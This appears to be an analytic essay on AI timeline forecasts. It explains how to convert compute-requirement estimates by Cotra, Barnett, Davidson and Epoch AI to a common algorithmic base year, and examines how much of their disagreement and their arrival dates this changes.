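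10^33.5 is the right answer for the middle of 2021. When algorithms improve at a constant rate, a weighted average of exponents applies to the average of the base years, taken with the same weights. Readers can therefore still use a published average if they know its inputs and weights, because they can calculate its base year. With 80% of the weight on Cotra, for example, the base year would be 2020.6.

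The trick doesn't work for an ordinary average of the FLOP figures, which is 5 × 10³⁴ here and almost entirely determined by Cotra's estimate. It also doesn't work for a mixture of two probability distributions, because each distribution needs a different shift. In both cases, the forecaster has to convert the estimates before combining them.

Averaging different kinds of numbers doesn't make sense, even after they have been correctly converted. The reviewer criticizes Davidson for doing this when he estimated the effective FLOP gap. Several of his lines of evidence are lower bounds, which should be combined by taking the largest, not the average. Likewise, a forecaster shouldn't average the Direct Approach's soft upper bound with Cotra's median just because both are in 2023-FLOP.

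### Leaving progress out altogether

In the earlier example, comparing a fixed 2020 requirement with physical compute puts TAI 7.2 years too late, a far larger error than any of the mismatched base years caused. Converting the requirement to 2023 only reduces the error to 4.8 years, because the comparison still omits algorithmic progress after 2023. This second mistake is probably more tempting, because a requirement updated to the present looks ready to compare with a projection of chips and spending.

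The error from this kind of omission also grows with time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, physical FLOP fall a further 0.48 OOM behind effective FLOP annually, whereas a double count from mismatched base years remains a fixed number of OOM. The omission therefore matters most for high requirements, which take longest to reach.

Forecasts before Cotra's had no explicit term for algorithmic progress. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same brain-based method as Moravec. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved this to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

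Multiplying the compute supply in the earlier forecasts by decades of algorithmic progress would count that progress twice. Their target was the brain's own processing power, which doesn't depend on the algorithms of 1988 or 2000. The forecasts in effect already assumed that researchers would have good enough algorithms by the time the hardware was ready.

### An audit for combined forecasts

A reader can check any forecast that takes its requirement from one source and its supply from another in six steps:

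1. Find the newest method or dataset that the requirement depends on. If it is later than the stated base year, the label is probably wrong.
2. Find the year in which the supply's algorithmic multiplier equals 1. It should be the requirement's base year.
3. Check that later progress either lowers the requirement or raises the supply, and doesn't do both.
4. Look for other amounts in effective FLOP, such as past training runs, lower capability thresholds and limits on progress. They need the same base year.
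5. List what the rate of progress includes. If it covers better data or thinking time, remove any separate adjustment for them.
6. Move the base year ten years later and recalculate both sides from the original figures, with the same rates. The date should stay the same apart from rounding.

Shifting the base year by ten years is unrealistic, but it makes small mistakes visible. The size of any movement in the date also helps to locate the mistake. In the example with threefold algorithmic progress and 12-fold growth in effective compute, ten years of algorithmic progress equal 4.8 OOM, which is 4.4 years of growth in effective compute. If the date moves 4.4 years earlier, the shift was applied only to the requirement, and if it moves 4.4 years later, the shift was applied only to the supply. A smaller movement suggests that the two sides use different rates or that their original base years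 didn't match.

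## How much of the disagreement disappears

Converting Cotra's and Barnett's estimates to the same year removes between 12% and 78% of the gap between them, depending on how fast algorithms improved from 2020 to 2023. At the best-supported rate, it removes a little under half. For some other pairs of estimates, conversion widens the gap.

### Cotra and Barnett

Cotra's overall median is about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and Barnett's central estimate is 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. As published, they are 3 OOM apart, or a factor of 1,000. Barnett's figure is already in 2023-FLOP, so only Cotra's has to change. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the calculation is

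progress from 2020 to 2023 = 3 × log₁₀ 3 = 1.43 OOM

Cotra's median in 2023-FLOP = 10^(35 − 1.43) = 10^33.57

remaining gap = 33.57 − 32 = 1.57 OOM

Converting the two estimates to a common base year removes 1.43 of the 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) between them, or 48%, and leaves them a factor of 37 apart. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, conversion removes only 0.36 OOM (12%) and leaves a factor of 435. If efficiency grew 6× a year, it removes 2.33 OOM (78%) and leaves a factor of less than 5.

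The best single estimate is that a little under half of the disagreement disappears, but anything from a fifth to three-quarters is plausible. Adjusting at the standard language-model rate of 2.7× a year removes 43% of the gap and leaves a factor of about 50. Using the low rate of 1.6× a year, for fixed data and model size, removes 20%. The 2.5-year doubling time is Davidson's assumption about progress toward AGI, and it is slower than any rate researchers measured for language models as a whole.

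Most other choices affect the result less than the rate does. Cotra's report is dated July 2020 and Barnett gave his estimate in May 2023, so the interval is two months short of three years, which changes the result by 0.08 OOM at 3× a year. Taking Cotra's median as 3 × 10³⁴, the low end of its range, narrows the published gap to 2.5 OOM. Conversion still removes 1.43 OOM, but that is now 58% of the gap. The remaining gap in OOM is therefore a better figure to report than the percentage removed.

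Scale dependence could matter as much as the rate of algorithmic progress. If newer methods scale slightly better, as in the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the 2.7× rate removes 62% of the gap instead of 43%. If the scaling exponents differed by 20%, Cotra's median would fall below Barnett's.

### The estimates in 2023-FLOP

The table gives every figure as a power of ten, so 35 means 10³⁵ FLOP. The numbers in brackets are ranges.

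| Estimate | As published | Base year | Doubling every 2.5 years | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, overall median (network medians) | 35 (31 to 38) | 2020 | 34.6 (30.6 to 37.6) | 33.6 (29.6 to 36.6) | 32.7 (28.7 to 35.7) |
| Davidson, median for AGI | 36 | 2020 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Epoch AI, upper bound (80% interval) | 34.7 (25.8 to 43.6) | 2022 | 34.6 (25.7 to 43.5) | 34.2 (25.3 to 43.1) | 33.9 (25.0 to 42.8) |
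| Epoch AI, adjusted (80% interval) | 31.9 (25.6 to 38.3) | 2023 | 31.9 (25.6 to 38.3) | 31.9 (25.6 to 38.3) | 31.9 (25.6 to 38.3) |
| Barnett, midpoint of first range (range) | 32.5 (30 to 35) | 2022 | 32.4 (29.9 to 34.9) | 32.0 (29.5 to 34.5) | 31.7 (29.2 to 34.2) |
| Barnett, May 2023 (one standard deviation) | 32 (29 to 35) | 2023 | 32 (29 to 35) | 32 (29 to 35) | 32 (29 to 35) |

Epoch AI's intervals come from uncertainty in two inputs. The standard deviation is 0.80 OOM for text length and 0.71 OOM for the factor by which human judges are slower than an ideal statistician, or 1.07 OOM combined. Under the 2022 scaling law, each additional OOM in either input adds 6.5 OOM to the compute requirement, so the requirement has a standard deviation of about 7 OOM. Including uncertainty about the scaling law itself would widen the interval further, but updating on the fact that TAI has not arrived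 would cut off much of the low end.

The six rows contain only two separate lines of evidence. Davidson took his distribution from Cotra, and Barnett's figures come from the same scaling-law method as Epoch AI's. The close match between Barnett's 10³² and Epoch AI's adjusted figure is therefore weak support for either.

Conversion at 3× a year completely reconciles Barnett's own two estimates, since the midpoint of his first range becomes 10^32.0.

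Davidson's and Barnett's estimates differ by 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) before conversion. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, converting both to a common base year reduces the gap to 2.6 OOM. This assumes that Davidson's figure uses 2020 algorithms. If the 2022 label on the model's website were right, the gap would still be 3.5 OOM.

### When conversion widens a gap

Suppose two forecasters publish a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, one for 2020 algorithms and the other for 2023 algorithms. The first forecaster thinks TAI is easier to train, even though the published figures match. In 2023-FLOP, the first requirement is 10^34.6, 10^33.6 or 10^32.7 at the three rates, and the second is still 10³⁵, so the forecasters disagree by 0.36, 1.43 or 2.33 OOM.

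Converting estimates to a common year always lowers the older estimate relative to the newer one. This narrows the gap if the older estimate was well above the newer one, as with Cotra and Barnett, and widens it if the older estimate was equal or lower. If the older estimate was only slightly higher, conversion can push it below the newer one and leave the two further apart than before.

Converting to a common base year can widen the gap between two estimates, as it does for Cotra's median and the Direct Approach's unadjusted figure. As published, they are 10³⁵ and 5 × 10³⁴, so Cotra's is twice as high. Their base years are two years apart, and progress of 3× a year over that time amounts to a factor of 9, so after conversion the Direct Approach's figure is 4.5 times higher than Cotra's. At 6× a year it is 18 times higher. The two end up closer together only at Davidson's slow rate, which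 puts them within 15% of each other. Treating the Direct Approach's figure as a 2023 estimate, as Epoch AI's footnote does, would make it 13.5 times higher than Cotra's at 3× a year.

Here the wider gap indicates better agreement. The Direct Approach's figure is a soft upper bound. Before conversion it is below Cotra's median, which would mean that Cotra thought the true requirement was more likely than not to exceed the bound. At 3× or 6× a year, the bound moves above the median, where an upper bound should be. Some conflict remains at all three rates, because Cotra gives 35% of the weight to possibilities centered above the bound.

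The gap is much larger when only similar kinds of training are compared. The Direct Approach assumes that a model learns by predicting text. Cotra's nearest equivalent is the short-horizon network, and several researchers told Cotra it was plausible that predicting what comes next would account for most of the training compute. The short-horizon hypothesis has a median of 10³¹ 2020-FLOP, which is 3.7 OOM below the Direct Approach's upper bound as published. Converting at 3× a year widens the gap to nearly 4.7 OOM. So the rough agreement between the overall figures depends on the heavy weight Cotra gives to longer-horizon training, which takes more compute.

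### Disagreement within each estimate

Converting two estimates to a common base year can move their medians closer together, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in either one. Cotra's neural-network medians span 7 OOM in both 2020-FLOP and 2023-FLOP, and Barnett's standard deviation is 3 OOM in any base year.

A rough calculation gives Cotra's whole distribution a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOM. It places each of the six hypotheses at its median, uses Cotra's weights, and leaves out the 10% chance that none of them is enough. The real figure must be larger, since each hypothesis is itself a wide distribution.

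The 3 OOM gap between Cotra's and Barnett's published medians is no more than one standard deviation of either distribution. If Barnett's exponent follows a normal distribution, Cotra's published median is at its 84th percentile, so it would not be very surprising under Barnett's forecast even before conversion. Converting to a common base year moves it to the 70th percentile if algorithmic progress is 3× a year, and to the 59th if it is 6× a year.

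Barnett and Besiroglu criticize Cotra's distribution for covering more than 20 OOM. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett says this makes it "relatively uninformative". Comparing widths doesn't require a common base year, so the criticism is fair on that point. But the Direct Approach is no narrower, since its standard deviation of 7 OOM gives a 95% interval of about 27 OOM. Epoch AI's later adjustment reduces the standard deviation to about 5 OOM, still more than Barnett's 3 OOM.

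Barnett and Besiroglu argue more convincingly that experiments could narrow their distribution. In one proposed test, volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. This would measure how much slower human judges are than an ideal statistician. The range between the 15th and 85th percentiles for that factor now corresponds to 9.6 OOM of compute. No comparable test exists for how much of the brain's evolution a training run has to repeat.

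### Upper bounds and central estimates

The 1.57 OOM left between Cotra and Barnett at 3× a year can be explained by Barnett's method, which started from an upper bound and lowered it to get a central estimate. The table divides this gap into two parts, in OOM, using Epoch AI's calculated bound as the intermediate step.

| Step | Doubling every 2.5 years | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
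| From Cotra's median to the Direct Approach's upper bound | −0.06 | +0.65 | +1.26 |
| From the upper bound to Barnett's estimate | −2.58 | −2.22 | −1.92 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | −2.64 | −1.57 | −0.67 |

Barnett's reduction of the upper bound explains all of the remaining gap at the two faster rates, 3× and 6× a year, and nearly all of it at the slowest. Without the reduction, his figure would be above Cotra's at the two faster rates, because starting from text gives a higher figure there than starting from brains.

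The reduction is a judgment. Epoch AI makes a similar reduction because developers may find a more efficient way to automate good reasoning than training a model to imitate people. That is very plausible, but it doesn't imply any particular number. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest estimating one by calculating the bound for human-level tic-tac-toe, chess and Go and comparing it with the compute that programs actually needed. If the bound were consistently 2 or 3 OOM too high for games, that would be some evidence for the reduction, although scientific work might be different.

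A later correction to the scaling law complicates this explanation. In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to data reconstructed from one of the original graphs and found that the published formula fitted the data badly. Convergence Analysis put the refitted constants into an Epoch AI notebook and got earlier dates for TAI. These constants (A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366) lower the upper bound on the compute requirement from 5 × 10³⁴ to about 3 × 10³² 2022-FLOP, a drop of 2.2 OOM.

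This drop comes from a changed description of the same models and methods, not from algorithmic progress, so it shouldn't go into a conversion factor. But at 3× a year, the corrected bound is almost exactly 10³² 2023-FLOP, which is Barnett's central estimate before any reduction. A reader who accepts the refit can therefore attribute the whole remaining gap to the difference in evidence. Also reducing the bound, as Barnett did, would give an estimate well below 10³² and further from Cotra's.

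### Different targets

The clearest difference in targets is that Davidson's model adds 1 OOM because AGI is harder to achieve than TAI. Without that OOM, his estimate matches Cotra's at every rate of algorithmic progress. At 3× a year, the base years account for 1.43 of the 4 OOM between Davidson's and Barnett's estimates, the target accounts for 1 OOM, and everything else accounts for 1.57 OOM.

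The single OOM is a guess, and the true difference could be much bigger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organization RAND, reports the results of a large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. These are dates rather than amounts of compute, and the later one includes the time it takes to put AI to use. Still, a 69-year difference between two similar-sounding targets suggests that forecasters who both say "TAI" may mean noticeably different things.

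Estimates can also differ in how much computation the trained model may use per task. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that increasing this computation by 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) can replace about 1 OOM of training. On that assumption, using 100 times as much computation per task lowers the training requirement by 1 to 2 OOM. Even combined techniques rarely lower it by more than a few OOM.

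None of the estimates in the table comes with a precise allowance for this. Two authors could therefore agree completely about how hard TAI is and still publish requirements 1 or 2 OOM apart, which is as large as the gap that conversion leaves between Cotra and Barnett. (Anyone who wants to use the converted figures in GATE has to convert them again, since it normally sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 at the start of its simulation, in 2025.)

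### Different evidence about the task and the model

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what a transformative model has to learn. In Cotra's estimate, this depends mainly on the effective horizon. Choosing the short-horizon network instead of the medium one lowers the requirement by 3.5 OOM, and choosing the long one raises it by the same amount. Text length has a similar role in the Direct Approach, with an even larger effect. Either choice can change the estimate by more than any reasonable conversion from 2020 to 2023.

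Evidence about model size matters less, at least between these two methods. Cotra's central network has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the Direct Approach's has 1.8 × 10¹⁵. These are surprisingly close, given that Cotra's estimate starts from the brain and the Direct Approach doesn't use it. Cotra notes that 1 OOM more computation in the model means about 2 OOM more in training, since a larger model also needs more data. By that rule, the sixfold difference in size adds roughly 1.6 OOM of training computation. Each OOM of uncertainty about the brain's processing power likewise becomes about 2 OOM in Cotra's training requirement.

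Converting estimates using rates of progress measured on text prediction also leaves out progress in shortening the horizon. Cotra expected researchers to get better at this, for example by letting people reward behavior that is likely to pay off later instead of waiting for the result. She thought they were more likely to manage it by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate version of her model would move probability toward shorter horizons over time.

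If researchers learned anything between 2020 and 2023 that makes shorter horizons more realistic, Cotra's estimate should fall by more than the conversion factor. Moving just part of the weight from medium to short horizons could lower the median by as much as a year or two of ordinary progress. But this would be a change in her view of the task, which published rates don't measure. It makes sense to apply the measured rate first and then state any change in the weights separately.

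### Published comparisons

Published comparisons of these forecasts mostly avoid the base-year problem by comparing something other than compute requirements. Convergence Analysis compares arrival dates. It finds that the Direct Approach's median is two decades earlier than Cotra's, and calls the two distributions "not vastly dissimilar". When a reader objected that two decades was a lot, the group replied that reasonable changes to the Direct Approach's least certain inputs also move its median by a few decades.

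Comparing the forecasts' dates requires no conversion if each forecast uses its own units consistently. But the two forecasts also assume different spending, hardware and rates of algorithmic progress, so the 20-year gap between their dates doesn't show how far apart their compute requirements are. The group doesn't compare the requirements themselves.

Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to different definitions and targets, but add that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. They don't mention in their summary that estimates of compute requirements can be based on different years' algorithms. This difference alone accounts for 0.4 to 2.3 orders of magnitude of the gap between Cotra and Barnett.

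A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* compared the requirements directly by entering Barnett's 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ into the online version of Davidson's model. Both entries were 1 OOM too low because Barnett was estimating the requirement for TAI and the model takes the requirement for AGI. The figures need no conversion for base year if the website's 2022 label is right, but if the model uses 2020 algorithms, they were also too low by two years of algorithmic progress.

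Barnett came closest to making both corrections. In the discussion under his May 2023 article, he entered 10³³ 2022-FLOP into Davidson's model to compare it with his own view, and he pointed out both the extra order of magnitude for AGI and the difference in base year. With both corrections, and his estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, his 10³² 2023-FLOP for TAI is equivalent to 2 × 10³³ 2022-FLOP for AGI, so his entry was too low by only a factor of 2. If the model's base year is 2020, the right entry is 8 × 10³³ 2020-FLOP.

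## What conversion does to forecast arrival dates

Changing a forecast's base year doesn't change its arrival date as long as the rate of algorithmic progress stays the same. A different rate would change the date, because the rate both converts the requirement from its original year to the present and sets how fast the supply of effective compute grows afterward.

The second effect is usually larger, because a conversion covers a few past years while a projection can cover decades. Suppose TAI requires 10³⁵ 2020-FLOP, the largest training run of 2023 uses 10²⁵ physical FLOP, and physical compute grows fourfold a year. The table varies the past and future rates separately.

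| Algorithms, 2020 to 2023 | Algorithms after 2023 | Requirement in 2023-FLOP | Years from 2023 to TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 2.5 years | 10^34.6 | 13.4 |
| 3× a year | Doubling every 2.5 years | 10^33.6 | 11.9 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 3× a year | 10^34.6 | 8.9 |
| 3× a year | 3× a year | 10^33.6 | 7.9 |

The faster past rate moves the forecast arrival of TAI 1 to 1.5 years earlier, and the faster future rate moves it about 4 years earlier. A forecast can use different rates for the two periods, since progress may speed up or slow down, as long as the requirement and the supply use the same rate for the same years.

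Two forecasters can agree on the converted requirement and still expect arrival dates decades apart. If both accept 10^33.6 2023-FLOP, the one who expects effective compute to grow 12-fold a year will forecast TAI for about 2031, and the one who expects it only to double each year will forecast TAI for the early 2050s.

### Crox's update of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer data. He changed the growth rates and the requirement, and reported the effect of each change separately.

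In Davidson's original settings, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year before AI starts to speed up that growth. Crox instead used Epoch AI's trends, in which physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, or about 12-fold in total. The model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth of research inputs, such as researchers and computing power, and assumes that each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To match the threefold trend, Crox kept the 1.25 and made inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

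Crox based his estimate of the compute requirement on existing models instead of the brain. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP to train, which he converted to about 5 × 10²⁶ 2022-FLOP, assuming algorithmic progress of 3× a year. That is a factor of 17, or about two and a half years of progress, which matches the time from the start of 2022 to the model's release in July 2024. Counting from the middle of 2022 would give a factor of 9. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so Crox guessed them from prices and got about 10²⁷ for o1 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

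He put the best systems of late 2024 at 10²⁷ 2022-FLOP and estimated that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over 5. Full automation would therefore require 2 × 10³² 2022-FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in the original.

| Growth rates | Requirement (2022-FLOP) | Full automation |
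|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | 10³⁶ | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's | 10³⁶ | late 2034 |
| Davidson's | 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's | 2 × 10³² | late 2028 |

(The 2040 comes from a single run of the model with central settings. Davidson's median across many simulations was 2043.)

Restating Davidson's 10³⁶ for 2022 at 3× a year would explain only 0.95 OOM of the 3.7 OOM fall in the requirement, even if 10³⁶ is really a 2020 figure. The rest comes from a different judgment about how close existing AI is to full automation, and that judgment depends heavily on the 2.5%. Crox admits that this percentage is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

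The two changes together save less time than the sum of their separate effects, because each OOM takes less time to cross when effective compute grows faster. At a constant 2.5-fold annual growth, 3.7 OOM take 9.3 years, and at 12-fold growth they take 3.4 years. In the model, the lower requirement saves about eight years at the old growth rates and six at the new ones. The saving at the new rates is probably well above 3.4 years because the model caps the share of the world's AI computing that one training run can use. With the higher requirement, growth reaches that cap and slows down before the requirement is met.

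Crox also worked out three scenarios in a spreadsheet. His central scenario reaches full automation in about 2028. The conservative one assumes a requirement of 10³⁵ and algorithmic progress of only 1.5× a year, and reaches full automation in the mid-2030s. The aggressive one has AI automating every task by the end of 2026. That forecast is almost certainly wrong, because AI was still far from doing so in early December.

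### Two rates in one run

The run that changes only the requirement mixes two rates of software progress. Crox converted Llama 3.1 to 2022-FLOP at 3× a year, but software progress on the supply side still follows Davidson's slower rate of one doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, two and a half years of progress are worth a factor of 2 instead of 17. The requirement is therefore about eight times (0.9 OOM) too high for the supply in this run.

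This mismatch in rates makes the date too late. Lowering the requirement by 3.7 OOM moved the date eight years earlier in this run, so lowering it by another 0.9 OOM would move it about two more. With matching rates, the new requirement alone would give full automation in about 2030 instead of 2032. The late 2028 date isn't affected, because that run uses 3× for both rates.

When a forecaster anchors the requirement to a current model and uses one rate of algorithmic progress throughout, the past rate cancels out and doesn't affect the arrival date. Crox's requirement is 5.3 OOM above the best systems of late 2024, regardless of how many 2022-FLOP those systems represent. He could have skipped the conversion by stating everything in 2024-FLOP, and then only the future rate would have affected the date.

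### Why Cotra's date looks late

In a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander used Crox's figures to explain why Cotra's forecast, centered on the 2050s, now seems about twenty years too late. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their biggest error was estimating algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when Epoch AI's data showed about 200%.

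The numbers support this diagnosis. The gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth is 0.47 OOM a year, and the algorithmic rate accounts for 0.36 of it. A rough calculation for Cotra's date points the same way. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, which is 12 OOM below her median requirement. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives her forecast an initial growth rate of 0.36 OOM a year, and at that pace the 12 OOM take until 2053. Replacing only the 30% with 200% raises growth to 0.72 OOM a year and moves the date to 2037. Using all of Epoch AI's numbers moves it to 2032. (Alexander's 3.6-fold growth would have given 2042 if it had continued, so it probably describes only the early years of the forecast.)

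Alexander blames the error on the choice of benchmark. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, and progress on harder tasks has been faster. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on the algorithmic forecast than on any of her model's other three main components. An earlier critic, Nostalgebraist, had argued that her elaborate model depended almost entirely on Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper computing, and had also mentioned the algorithmic forecast as a weak point. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist picked the wrong input but was right that one or two inputs decided the result.

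Davidson's model gives late 2034 when Crox updates only the growth rates with Epoch AI's numbers. Alexander overstates the effect of those numbers when he writes that they move the date to 2030. The 2030 figure is the average of Crox's three scenarios, all of which also lower the requirement.

That slip matters because Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors have held up well. In Crox's results, Davidson's requirement with fast growth gives an arrival date of late 2034, and a requirement thousands of times smaller with slow growth gives 2032. A plausible date is therefore poor evidence for the anchors. With the growth rate corrected, a requirement of 10³⁵ 2020-FLOP is compatible with current expectations, but so are much lower requirements.

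Alexander argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon network hardly changes the forecast. Critics of the retrospective replied that this doesn't make the middle anchor right. They noted that nematodes do most of the computing in the evolution anchor, and took this as a sign that the method produced numbers unrelated to how anyone would build AI.

They also compared the report to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, some errors cancel and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. This works only when no single guess is badly wrong. The error in Cotra's algorithmic rate becomes too large because a yearly rate compounds. A rate of 3× a year is only 2.3 times as high as 1.3×, but after ten years the difference is more than 4,000-fold. A forecaster who treats the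 rate as one input among several will badly underestimate how much the forecast depends on it.

The critics also replied that thinking time had caused much of the recent speed-up, and that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had expected. Their evidence was that each generation of GPT models up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used at most about 10 times as much as GPT-4. A defender of Cotra answered that long thinking soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

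### Tournament forecasts in both models

Forecast arrival dates can differ even when compute requirements agree, as a forecasting tournament shows most clearly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records) and 89 experts about AI spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, among other things. Rose Hadshar and the institute later put the answers into Cotra's model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, without changing either model's compute requirement.

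| Model | Median with its own inputs | With superforecasters' inputs | With experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2050 | about 2090 | similar to superforecasters |
| Direct Approach | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

In Cotra's model, most of the 40-year delay comes from physical compute. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every 2.5 years after 2025, while the superforecasters' answers implied a doubling every 8.4 years. Cotra's figure for how long the price of compute takes to halve was 2.5 years, and the superforecasters' was 4.1 years. Together, these differences slow the growth of physical compute from 0.24 to 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. The superforecasters also expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had expected $1 billion in 2025.

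However, the superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Their answers implied that the compute needed for a fixed result would halve every 1.6 years, compared with her 2 to 3.5 years. Their inputs would therefore convert her 2020 requirement to a lower figure in any later year, but her model still gave a much later arrival date with those inputs.

The same algorithmic forecast has the opposite effect in the Direct Approach, where it delays arrival. Its halving time of 1.6 years equals 0.19 OOM a year, which is faster than Cotra's rate but well below the 0.4 OOM a year that Epoch AI took from computer vision. This lower rate is the second-largest cause of the delay in that model, just behind slower spending growth. Epoch AI assumed spending would grow 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%.

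These results are better evidence of how sensitive the models are than of when TAI will arrive. Some of the tournament's inputs were out of date almost immediately. As Hadshar notes, if Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million to train by August 2022, before the forecasters settled on $35 million for 2024. The questions also didn't match the models exactly. The algorithms question was about image classification, and the hardware question was about retail prices, although large companies pay less. The superforecasters didn't accept the models' conclusions either. They gave TAI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%.

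### The largest training runs in 2020-FLOP

Another way to test an old requirement is to convert current training runs back to its base year. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so converting its compute to a 2020 base year covers five years of algorithmic progress.

Figures for 2026 are less certain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier runs. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov uses the same number as a guess for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0.

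On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese-language report, adds that some took considerably less. According to backslashN, the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training.

| Training run | Physical FLOP | Doubling every 2.5 years | 3× a year | 6× a year |
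|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run, 2026 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Most Claude models, 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 5 × 10²⁶ | under 7 × 10²⁸ | under 5 × 10³⁰ |

Converting the same 2026 run at the three rates gives results almost 4 orders of magnitude apart. A rate of 2.7× a year up to 2023 and 6× afterward fits the measurements best and gives 1.3 × 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP.

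The last row probably understates the Claude models, because a single yearly rate describes average progress across the field and McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. The disclosure is also some evidence for a fast rate. If a Claude model of 2026 outperforms Grok 4 after less than a fifth of the training compute, the compute needed for that level of ability fell more than fivefold in about a year. But this compares two different labs, and xAI may have used more compute than it needed.

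The disclosure also raises the question of whether physical compute is still growing as fast as it was. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026, eight times Sharma's estimate. Labs usually keep these numbers secret, so there may be larger unannounced runs. If there aren't, growth in physical compute has slowed, and a projection that still uses 12-fold growth in effective compute requires faster algorithmic progress to make up the difference.

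Algorithmic progress may well have sped up in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If physical compute had grown steadily, a constant yearly multiplier for algorithmic progress would not produce this acceleration.

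Physical compute may not have grown steadily. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing capacity all at once. In that case, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the slope since February. We can't tell from the published losses whether this happened without knowing the compute used to train each model. The losses also leave out part of the progress, because pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterward, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

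### Comparing 2026 models with the old requirements

The next table shows how far a 2026 run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is from several requirements, in OOM.

| Requirement (2020-FLOP) | Doubling every 2.5 years | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime: 10²⁸ | 0.8 below | 1.3 above | 3.1 above |
| Cotra, short horizon: 10³¹ | 3.8 below | 1.7 below | 0.1 above |
| Davidson, 20% of tasks: 10³² | 4.8 below | 2.7 below | 0.9 below |
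| Cotra, medium horizon: 3 × 10³⁴ | 7.3 below | 5.1 below | 3.3 below |
| Cotra, overall median: 10³⁵ | 7.8 below | 5.7 below | 3.9 below |

Since TAI hasn't arrived, a training run that passes the median compute requirement under one of Cotra's hypotheses is evidence against that hypothesis. It doesn't rule the hypothesis out, because the median is the middle of a wide distribution. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, developers have passed the median for the lifetime hypothesis, to which Cotra gave only 5% of her weight. At 6× a year, they have also just reached the median for the short-horizon hypothesis, and she gave the two hypotheses a combined 25%.

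A fast rate of algorithmic progress therefore has two opposite effects on an updated forecast. It puts today's models closer to Cotra's original median, but it also means developers have already tried more of the low compute requirements without success, which raises the updated median.

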